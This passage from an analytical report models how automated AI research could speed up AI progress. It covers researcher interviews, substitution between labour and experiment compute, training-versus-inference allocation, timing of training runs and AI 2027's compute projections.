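People who run experiments for a living might have better-informed guesses. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a company where AI copies of the staff provide 900 times the labour, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, while compute for training and experiments grows as usual.

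Each researcher chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken in this scenario. The interviewers then asked how quickly the company would make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. They also asked about ways to work around a compute shortage, such as avoiding every bug or running each experiment at the smallest useful scale.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and time needed with automation | Implied speed-up | Speed-up of experiments from smaller scales |
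|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | More than from avoiding all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 | 15 to 20% |

The interviewers summarise the overall range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They disagreed most about how much more they could get from the same compute. Researcher 3, who gave the highest overall figure, expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments and at least another tenfold from better priorities. Researcher 1 expected gains of 5 and 20 per cent from the same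 two changes. One interviewee warned that some methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For instance, training on people's ratings of a model's answers might not have improved GPT-2.

These answers are consistent with very different exponents. With equal weights and no duplicated work, 900 times the labour gives a speed-up of 2 if the exponent is −1, 10 if it is −0.2 and 17 if it is −0.1, all within the range. The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also provides extra compute to run the copies, so the interviewees didn't have to say how many experiments they would give up to run more of them.

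### Experiments on research itself

By September 2026 the evidence had changed little. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, call it mixed. They accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but say it is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and might get better at it. Chan and colleagues conclude that more data is needed to settle the question.

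Chan and colleagues base their estimates of diminishing returns on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who thought that existing data had little more to offer and proposed experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve algorithms. Another would test whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would measure how much past software progress came from better data, because progress that depends on data may not speed up when labour becomes abundant. Ho and Whitfill warned that a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies could afford.

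Cunningham and colleagues want developers to randomise both the labour and the compute that teams receive. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap and would help estimate the weights, but as the table of exponents shows, answers about doubling can't reveal a ceiling on progress that lies far beyond a doubling.

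AI labour would make such an experiment cheaper and widen the range of labour it could test. A developer can give one team 1,000 times as much agent time as another, but not 1,000 times as many people. The developer could then increase experiment compute tenfold for some teams with little labour and some with a great deal. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, research effort would rise 3.2-fold for both groups. With an exponent of −0.2, it would rise 2.8-fold where labour was scarce and 5.7-fold where it was abundant, a difference that an experiment might detect.

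Some of the tools for estimating $\sigma$ now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that gives an AI research agent a budget for generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. Experimenters can measure the return to experiment compute by changing the budget and keeping everything else fixed. *TasteVal* (2026) holds compute fixed and compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The researcher has 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 within a limit of 120 hours. A separate coding agent writes and runs the tests, so differences in coding skill should matter less. Estimating $\sigma$ requires varying labour and compute together, which neither design does by itself.

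In *MLS-Bench* (2026), AI agents generally scored lower when they could choose how to divide part of their compute among experiments, a result that bears on Davidson's hope that better-designed experiments can save compute. In the standard set-up, an agent trying to improve the training of language models gets three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a variant with five such tasks, five agents could divide the compute of the first two runs among experiments of any number and size. They could still have chosen two full runs, so good judgement should have left them no worse off.

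The agents of early 2026 were therefore poor at the skill that would let labour replace compute. But the tasks were small, and the experiment compared two ways of using the same budget without varying the amount of labour, so we can't estimate $\sigma$ from it. It does suggest that a developer would save more experiments by running a better agent than by running more copies of one with this weakness.

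## Training a better model or using the present one

If an agent chooses its experiments badly, running a thousand copies of it will not improve those choices much. The developer could instead use the compute to train a better model, but that model is available only when the training run ends, and until then the run takes chips from experiments and from the automated researchers already at work. So the developer has to decide how much compute to devote to training better automated researchers, and when to stop improving its methods and start the run.

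### How far inference can replace training

A model can often make up for a smaller training run by doing more computation each time someone uses it. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares five techniques that exchange one kind of compute for the other. Two of them, overtraining and pruning, use more compute in training to save it in inference. Overtraining a small model means training it on more data than usual, so that it performs like a larger one but needs less compute to run. Pruning means removing the least important weights from a trained model and then training what is left. The other three techniques save training compute by having the model reason in steps, search through more moves in a game, or answer the same question many times and keep the best answer.

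The exchange rate depends on the task:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code with automatic tests | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

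The savings are limited. When Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents to play the board game Hex, weak players could replace a tenfold larger training run with about 40 times as much search, but this trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection. Techniques that work in similar ways also interfere with each other, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

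These estimates are older than today's reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, reports a later check in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It uses GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a larger model that used about 111,000. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the token counts differ by about 1.2. The smaller model probably also needed less compute per token, so the extra compute it used to match the larger model may have been less than either figure suggests. This comparison covers only one score on one test.

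AI research includes tasks from every row of the table. An agent trying to speed up code can check each attempt in seconds, so making many attempts with the present model may work as well as using a better one. But an agent with 50 ideas for training language models needs experiment compute to test each idea, and the table leaves out that compute. If experiments are scarce, the developer has a stronger reason to train a model that gets more of its ideas right the first time.

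### The case for an even balance

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil used the trade-off to argue that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training models and on running them. If a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of ten, it could use 10 units for each and give users the same performance with 20 units instead of 101.

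The general rule follows from minimising total compute. Let $m$ be the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If the developer multiplies training compute, $T$, by $x$, it can divide the model's total inference compute, $I$, by $x^m$ and keep the same performance. The total is then

$$xT + \frac{I}{x^{m}}$$

No change in $x$ can reduce this if $T = mI$, so the best share for training is

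$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

This share is half if $m$ is 1 and two-thirds if $m$ is 2. Moderate errors in the split waste little compute. With $m$ at 2, a developer that split 300 units evenly could get the same performance from about 283 with the best split. One use would take at least ten times as much compute as the other only if $m$ were at least 10 or at most 0.1, and Erdil found no evidence for such extreme values.

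Villalobos and Atkinson's figures support a range of shares. Starting from the models of 2023, they expected that cutting either training or inference compute by a factor of ten would take 10 to 100 times as much of the other on most language tasks. The exchange rate therefore gets worse whichever way the developer moves. At the middle of both ranges, a developer with a training share between 40 and 60 per cent could not reduce its total compute.

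Erdil's argument assumes that the trade-off is available near the developer's current position, though it need not extend far. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance how much people will use the model, and that compute costs the same whenever it is used. Epoch AI acknowledges that future compute is usually cheaper and that memory bandwidth can limit inference more than training, but expects neither to change the rough result. The more serious risk is that developers run out of known ways to reduce inference compute while demand keeps growing. Inference could then take most of the compute, and a larger training run would no longer help.

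OpenAI's 2024 accounts are a weak test of the argument. Training made up 22 per cent of combined training and inference compute if we count only final runs as training, or 74 per cent if we count all R&D compute. It is unclear which figure to compare with Erdil's half, because the formula leaves out experiments even though they also improve models and reduce the compute needed to run them.

If a developer uses automated researchers, $I$ includes both their inference and its customers'. Heavy customer use can therefore justify a larger training run, which also gives the automated researchers a better model without a separate run.

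### More researchers or better ones

Epoch AI gives an example in which a developer uses $10^{26}$ calculations for training and the same number for inference. If the developer doubled inference, it could run twice as many copies of the model and double its output. Doubling training instead would also double output, because each unit of inference would achieve twice as much. Doubling both would quadruple output with only twice the total compute. Returns increase in this way because the developer trains the model only once and every copy benefits.

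The example assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, which is doubtful in research because parallel researchers partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that compute could go into fewer but smarter researchers, and this duplication makes their suggestion more attractive. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute. A training run ten times larger would then produce a model that takes about 3.2 times as much compute to run, so the same chips would support about a third as many researchers.

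In the AI Futures Model, losing two-thirds of the coders would cut experiment throughput by at most a factor of 1.8. Replacing researchers of median taste with ones at the 99.9th percentile would multiply the value of that throughput by 3.7. The developer would gain overall if a tenfold larger run improved taste that much, but nobody has shown that it would. The calculation also leaves out the run's cost and duration, whereas extra copies of the present model can start work today.

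### How GATE chooses the shares

Epoch AI's *GATE* finds the training and inference shares by optimisation. Its social planner wants people to consume as much as possible over time, with two adjustments. Consumption counts for less the later it comes, by 5 per cent a year on the default settings, and each extra dollar matters less to people who already consume a lot. Every year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides effective compute between training and inference:

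$$D + \sum_i K_i \le AQ$$

Here $D$ is the effective compute the planner adds to the largest training run, $K_i$ is the effective compute that runs AI workers on task $i$, and $Q$ is the usable computing capacity of the world's chips. A larger training run lets AI do more kinds of task, and more inference compute puts more AI workers on each task it can do.

*GATE* includes Villalobos and Atkinson's trade-off with a default slope of 2, so a task that would normally need a training run ten times as large can instead be done with 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI lets inference vary by five orders of magnitude. It took four as the midpoint of the two-to-six range for extra inference and added one because developers can also overtrain less. This can replace two and a half orders of magnitude of training, so AI can do tasks that would normally need a run up to 316 times as large. That is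 within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave for combined techniques, but they didn't expect every task to benefit that much, so the planner can probably rely too heavily on inference for ordinary tasks.

The optimisation covers 160 years in yearly steps. The equations are too complex to solve exactly, so a computer starts from a guess at all the planner's decisions and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the total value of consumption. The equations still imply the general shape of the path. At first AI can do only about a tenth of tasks. More AI workers on those tasks add little while people still have to do the rest, so the planner has a strong reason to train. Epoch AI's paper gives no figure for the starting shares, but Kumar and Manning put GATE's training share at 90 per cent, far above the share that developers' final runs take. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, running it becomes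 more valuable, and compute should move towards inference.

In GATE, AI can do every task once the largest training run reaches 1/316 of full size, which is the size at which every task needs only its minimum inference compute. At 1/316, the hardest tasks need 100,000 times their minimum. Further training only reduces the compute needed to run the AI, and beyond full size it has no benefit in the equations, so the planner should stop. This happens because GATE has a fixed list of human tasks and includes no benefit from doing them better than people can. A developer that wanted superhuman researchers would have good reason to keep training.

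GATE doesn't include experiment compute. Software efficiency rises with the money the planner spends on software research, which uses none of the chips in the compute constraint. Epoch AI estimated the starting amount, 5 billion dollars a year for the whole world, by multiplying 50,000 researchers by a salary of 100,000 dollars. OpenAI alone spent about that much on R&D compute in 2024. AI workers contribute to software research only indirectly, by raising the world's output, part of which the planner can spend on research. GATE therefore finds the best division of compute between training AI and using it throughout the economy, and we can't use it to divide a developer's chips between experiments and automated researchers.

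Epoch AI itself advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The announcement of *GATE* acknowledges that, with the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 per cent of world output to AI, or nearly 20 trillion dollars a year.

GATE also has a single training run that never ends. Epoch AI calls this "clearly false" but expects it to make little difference, because training compute has grown so quickly that the most recent additions make up most of the total. The simplification is reasonable for a forecast covering decades, but it leaves out the decision about when to train, which can matter a lot within a single year when the stock of compute is fixed and software is improving rapidly.

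### When to stop experimenting

bhalstead, of the AI Futures team, described a simple version of the timing problem in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. If a developer wants its best model to have as much effective compute as possible at the end of the year, it should use all its chips for experiments and then, at a certain point, switch them all to training.

We can work out when to switch if full-time experiments raise software efficiency at a constant continuous rate $g$. Let software efficiency start at 1, and let the run use the software available when it begins. With a compute stock of $C$ and a run that fills the last $\tau$ years of a one-year plan, the new model's effective compute is

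$$C\,\tau\,e^{g(1-\tau)}$$

Delaying the run by a day improves the software, which raises the value of the whole run in proportion to $g$. The delay also removes a day of training, which matters more the shorter the run is. The two effects cancel when $g = 1/\tau$, so the best run lasts $1/g$ years. If that is longer than the time available, the developer should start training immediately.

For software that improves threefold a year, $g$ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the best one-year plan at that rate and with faster research.

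| Speed of research | Months of experiments | Months of training | Effective compute compared with training all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold growth a year | 1.1 | 10.9 | 0.5% more |
| Twice as fast | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 times |
| Three times as fast | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3 times |
| Five times as fast | 9.8 | 2.2 | 16 times |

At threefold growth, the developer gains almost nothing from experimenting first. If research is five times faster, a developer that trains all year ends up with a far worse model than one that experiments first. The exact length of the training run matters less. A run half as long as the best one loses 18 per cent of the effective compute, and a run twice as long loses 26 per cent.

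These figures are rough, partly because real developers achieved roughly threefold growth without using all their chips for experiments. If full-time experiments raised $g$ by a fifth, the best training run would last about nine months instead of eleven. Research at five times the usual speed would have to improve software 243-fold in a year to keep $g$ constant. If ideas got harder to find, $g$ would fall, and the developer should stop experimenting earlier and train for longer.

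### Why developers don't work this way

The all-or-nothing plan depends on an artificial deadline. At threefold growth, a developer that wanted the best model in six months would do no experiments, because six months is less than eleven. If it planned this way for every six-month deadline, it would never improve its software. Real developers release models every few months and still use most of their R&D compute for experiments. They must value software progress beyond the next release, since a better method helps every later model. They also need new models before the end of the year, to sell and to do research.

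Diminishing returns also make a sudden switch less attractive. The first experiments a team runs are usually worth more than the last, so a developer should reduce experiments gradually as the deadline approaches.

The plan also works only if every chip can be used in one enormous run. Even on the highest estimate, the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 was only about a quarter of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2024, so most of the company's chips could do other work during the run. This doesn't affect the $1/g$ rule much, though. The developer still has to decide when to start the run on its training cluster, and the run's software still improves with each day of delay, even if the experiments take place on other chips.

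Developers can also update a model without repeating the whole training run, by changing its behaviour with reinforcement learning or adding training on synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was under market pressure and a larger run would have taken longer. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI seems to have put more effort into better methods and a quick release than into the size of the run, and the year-end plan cannot represent this choice.

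bhalstead's alternative was the smoothed training budget described earlier, which averages training over the year. If we use $1/g$ for the length of the run and put 30 per cent of the chips in the training system, training takes 27 per cent of the year's compute at threefold growth. With research five times faster, it takes 5.5 per cent, a fall in the same direction as AI 2027's training share.

But that fall depends on his assumption of one main run a year. A developer with two-month runs could fit in five a year, and training's share would return to 27 per cent. Whether faster research reduces the training share therefore depends on how often the developer wants a new model, which is a fixed input to the smoothed budget.

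### The longest useful run

Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of compute, and it projected that frontier models would reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent range of 2025 to 2029. Increases in run length have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, that growth will slow unless developers use more chips at once, by building training clusters faster or spreading a run across several clusters.

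The $1/g$ rule helps explain why runs are shorter than the eleven months in the table. A developer that waits gets better software, and usually more chips as well. If the number of chips available for a run grows at a continuous rate $h$, the best length becomes

$$\tau = \frac{1}{g+h}$$

OpenAI's compute stock grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so $h$ was about 1.5. With threefold software growth, the best length for a training run would be about four and a half months. This is within the range of 90 to 165 days that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, although one match could easily be a coincidence.

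Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of compute fixed, which makes $h$ zero. If software progress stayed at its usual pace, the developer should train for longer, because waiting would bring no extra chips. Faster software progress shortens the best run, which returns to four and a half months at about 2.4 times the usual pace. Fixed compute also removes the easiest response to Epoch AI's limit, since any extra chips for the run have to come from experiments, automated researchers or customers.

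### Does progress need a new training run?

If better methods worked only in newly trained models, even very fast researchers would have to wait for each run to finish before using their discoveries. When run length follows the $1/g$ rule, software improves by a factor of about 2.7 during each run, whatever the value of $g$, because faster research shortens the run in proportion. If each run started as soon as the last one finished, the model in use would lag the latest software by a factor of 2.7 to 7.4. Shorter runs would also use less compute.

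So having to retrain would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't necessarily stop it. Davidson and Houlden reached a similar conclusion when they simulated training runs that become shorter. Both results assume that a developer can keep shortening its runs and that the new model doesn't need months of testing before it can do research.

Some improvements need very little retraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some changes made after the main training run gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1 per cent of the training cost. At threefold growth a year, that equals 1.5 to 2.7 years of software progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic of a further threefold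 gain from later enhancements, such as better prompting and tool use. If both figures are right, about half of each year's improvement, measured on a log scale, can be applied to an existing model.

This half may not be able to continue alone. Many of these enhancements use more inference, so each automated researcher needs more compute. They also depend on what the original model learned, and a developer that never trained a new one might run out of improvements to add. In Epoch AI's example of increasing returns, doubling software efficiency would let a developer double output without retraining, by running twice as many copies of its model. Training a new model with the better software would then raise output to four times its original level.

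A developer might also continue training an old model instead of starting again. *GATE* cites Matthew Barnett's argument that recycling models saves little because training budgets grow quickly. If the new run is ten times as large as the last one and uses software three times as efficient, the old run can add only about 3 per cent to the new model's effective compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the two runs might be the same size, and the old one could add up to 33 per cent with the same software improvement.

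Recycling is therefore more valuable under the conditions that these takeoff models assume, but the developer benefits only if its new methods work with the old weights. A better mixture of training data probably would, but a new architecture (the basic design of the network) might not. If automated researchers found many improvements that were incompatible with the old weights, the developer would have to keep training from scratch.

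## How the division changes as research is automated

As AI systems improve and take over more research, a developer has to keep changing how it divides its compute. In AI 2027's compute forecast, Dean projects how one leading company would do this between 2024 and the end of 2027. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

### The path in AI 2027

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
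|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| *Automated researchers as a share of the two research uses* | 20% | 38% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 18% | 15% |

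The last row is calculated from the rows for experiments and automated researchers. Over the period, experiments gain 31 percentage points of the company's compute, while training and customers lose 20 points each. Training still gets about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, compared with 100,000 in 2024, because Dean expects the company's total compute to grow 60-fold. He expects no large pre-training runs in 2027 (pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data). The company would instead keep improving the large model it trained in 2026.

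The 1 per cent of compute for automated researchers in 2024 covers employees' early use of new models, which Dean equates to about 16 minutes of generated output per employee per day. He expects the share to reach 6 per cent in early 2027 and stay there, because a higher share would create an "abundance of research labour and lack of experiment compute". He is therefore treating labour and experiments as complements.

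The projected share for automated researchers looks plausible so far. It is 4 per cent of all compute in 2026, or about 6 per cent of R&D compute. The earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's agent spending gave 3 to 10 per cent of R&D compute, depending on the number of researchers.

The rise and fall in the last row is less certain, because it depends on the very low starting figure for experiments. OpenAI's "research" category alone took about 29 per cent of its compute in 2024. If experiments took 29 per cent in both 2024 and 2026, the automated researchers' share of the two uses would rise throughout, from 3 per cent to 12 and then 15. The 2024 figure for automated researchers is also rough. Dean estimates that they used about 1,000 H100s, which would be 0.4 per cent of the company's compute, not 1 per cent.

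### Why the best share can rise and then fall

Even if the starting figures are wrong, the best share of compute for automated researchers could still rise and then fall. The earlier CES formula assumed that AI did all the research. It implied that, when the inputs are complements, better software always reduces this share. Adding human staff to the formula means the share could rise at first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100 human researchers and 100 units of research compute. Experiments and labour have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. One unit of compute runs the equivalent of $A$ human researchers, where $A$ is software efficiency and starts at 1. Labour is then $100 + AK$ and experiment compute is $100 - K$. The last unit adds the same in either use when labour is $\sqrt{A}$ times experiment compute, which gives

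$$K = \frac{100\left(\sqrt{A}-1\right)}{A+\sqrt{A}}$$

The table shows the best number of units for automated researchers at this elasticity and at three others.

| Elasticity of substitution | $A = 1$ | $A = 4$ | $A = 9$ | $A = 100$ | $A = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 32 | 37 | 35 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 38 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 75 | 89 | 99 | almost 100 |

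At the start, moving a unit of compute from experiments to automated researchers would add 1 per cent to labour and take 1 per cent from experiments, so the developer gains nothing. When a unit runs four researchers ($A = 4$), the same move adds 4 per cent to labour and is clearly worthwhile. With an elasticity of 0.5, the best amount of compute to give automated researchers peaks at about 17 units, when $A$ is nearly 6. As $A$ rises further, the developer can get more labour from less compute. At $A = 100$, 8 units do the work of about 820 people, and at $A = 10{,}000$ a single unit does the work of nearly 10,000.

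When the inputs are substitutes, the amount keeps rising. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes $K = 100(1 - 1/A)$, so the developer ends up running almost no experiments.

If the elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1, research inference peaks when automated researchers supply $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ times as much labour as human staff. This ratio is 1 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and nearly 7 if $\sigma$ is 0.87. It doesn't depend on the weights or on the amount of research compute. In principle, a developer could use the ratio to judge when to stop adding chips for automated researchers, but would need to know $\sigma$ and measure AI labour in units of human labour.

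A developer that doesn't adjust the division loses a moderate amount of research effort. If it still used 17 units for automated researchers at $A = 10{,}000$, it would get 15 per cent less research effort than with the best division. If it used only one unit at $A = 9$, it would lose about 17 per cent.

Growth in compute can also cause the early rise. With 400 units instead of 100 and the same staff, the developer should already use 150 of them for automated researchers at $A = 1$, because people would be scarce relative to chips. In Dean's projection, the compute for experiments and automated researchers together grows 32-fold between 2024 and 2026. A company could hardly expand its human staff that fast, so it would have reason to run more AI researchers even if software didn't improve.

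In the projection, the ratio of research inference to experiments falls by 60 per cent during 2027. Assuming AI does nearly all the research by then, that is the right adjustment for an elasticity of 0.5 if each chip provides about six times as much labour at the end of the year as at the beginning. For an elasticity of 0.87, each chip would have to provide roughly a thousand times as much. Dean's figures for the number and speed of AI copies imply that the number of tokens per chip less than doubles, so most of the gain would have to come from better work per token. He expects the AI to advance from a superhuman coder to superintelligence during the year, but there is no agreed way to convert that advance into a number of researchers.

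### Do experiments get cheaper too?

These calculations assume that better software reduces the compute needed to run automated researchers but not the compute needed to run an experiment. Forethought's simulation makes a similar assumption. Davidson, who worked on that simulation, questioned the assumption in the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper. He argued that a developer that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers.

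If he is right, both inputs to research double and research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Once human labour is negligible, the growth rate of software becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R_0^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $R_0$ is the research effort that the same chips would provide with the original software. Progress then accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, even if labour and experiments are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu had concluded that, with complements, acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find.

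Whitfill accepted the point, provided that the same algorithmic progress helps both uses of compute. Another commenter expected the compute efficiency of experiments to improve more slowly than that of AI labour, so Davidson wrote a separate equation for each. Whitfill then worked out that if experiments and labour are complements, the kind of efficiency that improves more slowly becomes the bottleneck. Progress can still accelerate if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ for both kinds. He wrote that this had changed his view, because whether the two are complements or substitutes matters only if one kind of efficiency can accelerate and the other can't.

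The concession also affects the estimate of $\sigma$. If better software has been making experiments cheaper all along, the price of effective experiment compute fell faster than the original regression assumed. When Whitfill repeated the regression with software efficiency doubling every eight months, the raw-compute estimate of $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. So Davidson's argument removes one obstacle to a software intelligence explosion but weakens the evidence that labour can easily replace experiments.

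It makes a large difference to the best division. If experiments and automated researchers get cheaper at the same rate, the best amount in the 100-unit example is

$$K = 50 - \frac{50}{A}$$

for any elasticity. The developer should raise the automated researchers' share towards half of research compute and then leave it there. If experiments get cheaper only in proportion to $\sqrt{A}$, with an elasticity of 0.5, the best amount peaks at about 30 units and falls to 23 at $A = 100$ and 9 at $A = 10{,}000$. The later fall therefore depends on how much faster AI labour gets cheaper than experiments do.

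Tadepalli has collected estimates that help compare the two rates. One, based on the prices of open-weight models, is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, with a wide range of 1.5 to 6.8. Another is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.7-fold a year. If experiments follow the training figure and automated researchers follow the inference figure, the two rates are close. With an elasticity of 0.5 and AI doing all the research, the best ratio of research inference to experiments would then fall by only about 9 per cent a year.

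However, Tadepalli also cites work by Gundlach and others in which gains that didn't depend on training scale totaled only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. If small experiments benefit only from these gains, the best ratio would fall by more than 40 per cent a year. The answer could change again if research moves from testing designs to producing training data, as one forum commenter suggested. Experiments would then consist largely of inference, and the compute they need would fall at about the same rate as the compute needed to run automated researchers.

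Forethought's interviewees expected savings from better-designed and smaller experiments, but these savings come from more or better labour. The elasticity of substitution already accounts for them, so a model that also lowered the price of experiments for this reason would double-count the gain.

Better software doesn't by itself let a developer run more tests near the size of its best models. Whitfill suggested that a developer might get around this if it were to "freeze the frontier". It would stop making its best model more capable and use better software to train a model of the same quality with less compute. Davidson agreed that this was possible, at least for a while.

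A developer that uses 40 units of compute for training and 20 for experiments can run half of one full-size test. If software efficiency doubles and the developer uses the gain to train a better model, it can still run only half a test, because a full-size run still takes 40 units. If it keeps the model's capability the same instead, a full-size run takes 20 units, so it can run one whole test. It could run a second by moving the 20 units it no longer needs for training to experiments.

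Freezing the frontier would therefore shift compute from training to experiments, as in AI 2027, although Dean expects the models to keep getting more capable. The drawback is that the automated researchers would become more numerous but not much smarter. Davidson answered that the developer could freeze the frontier for some time, then either use its huge workforce to develop superintelligence or use its efficient algorithms to train models with far more compute. But some methods work only in larger models, so experiments at the frozen size might not reveal the methods the developer needs for the next step.

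### When AI can do only some of the research

Tadepalli's task model drops the earlier assumption that research inference can replace human researchers at any task. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, which he calls its capability, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a unit of research inference does on the automated tasks. An AI that does the same task better also counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately with less inference.

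Let $X$ be the total AI labour that the research inference compute provides, measured in human researchers. When AI learns to do more tasks, the developer spreads this labour over more of them and the amount for each task, $X/\alpha$, goes down. Human staff, $H$, concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those gets more labour, $H/(1-\alpha)$. The two amounts are equal at the threshold

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{X}{H+X}$$

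Beyond the threshold, AI labour is spread so thinly that people should return to some of the automated tasks. Research output is then $H + X$ (Tadepalli writes $L$ for human staff), and automating more tasks does not increase it.

Suppose there are 100 human researchers and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table shows research output, which is 100 without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 300 | AI labour of 3,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
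|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 171 | 177 | 178 |
| 50% | 300 | 387 | 400 |
| 75% | 400 | 1,231 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 400 | 2,703 | 10,000 |

With AI labour of 300, the threshold is 75 per cent of tasks, above which research output stays at 400 even if AI can do more of them. If AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by less than a third, because human labour still limits progress on the other half.

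For the same reasons, neither kind of improvement can sustain acceleration alone if compute and human staff are fixed. Let $\eta$ be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, and let $\mu$ be the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. A software intelligence explosion requires

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

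where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between tasks. If cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour has to more than double, and so does the ceiling that the human-only tasks place on output. The smaller of $r_E$ and $r_C$ determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates $r_E$ and $r_C$ from recent growth rates. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts $r_E$ at 1.07, barely above the minimum. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He infers from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives an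 $r_C$ of 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for $r_E$ and 0.60 to 8.22 for $r_C$. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a firmer result. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

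The estimate of $r_E$ depends on how he measures research input. He uses growth in staff, although experiment compute was also growing and probably contributed to the same progress. If research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, $r_E$ would fall to 0.84 and the efficiency condition would fail.

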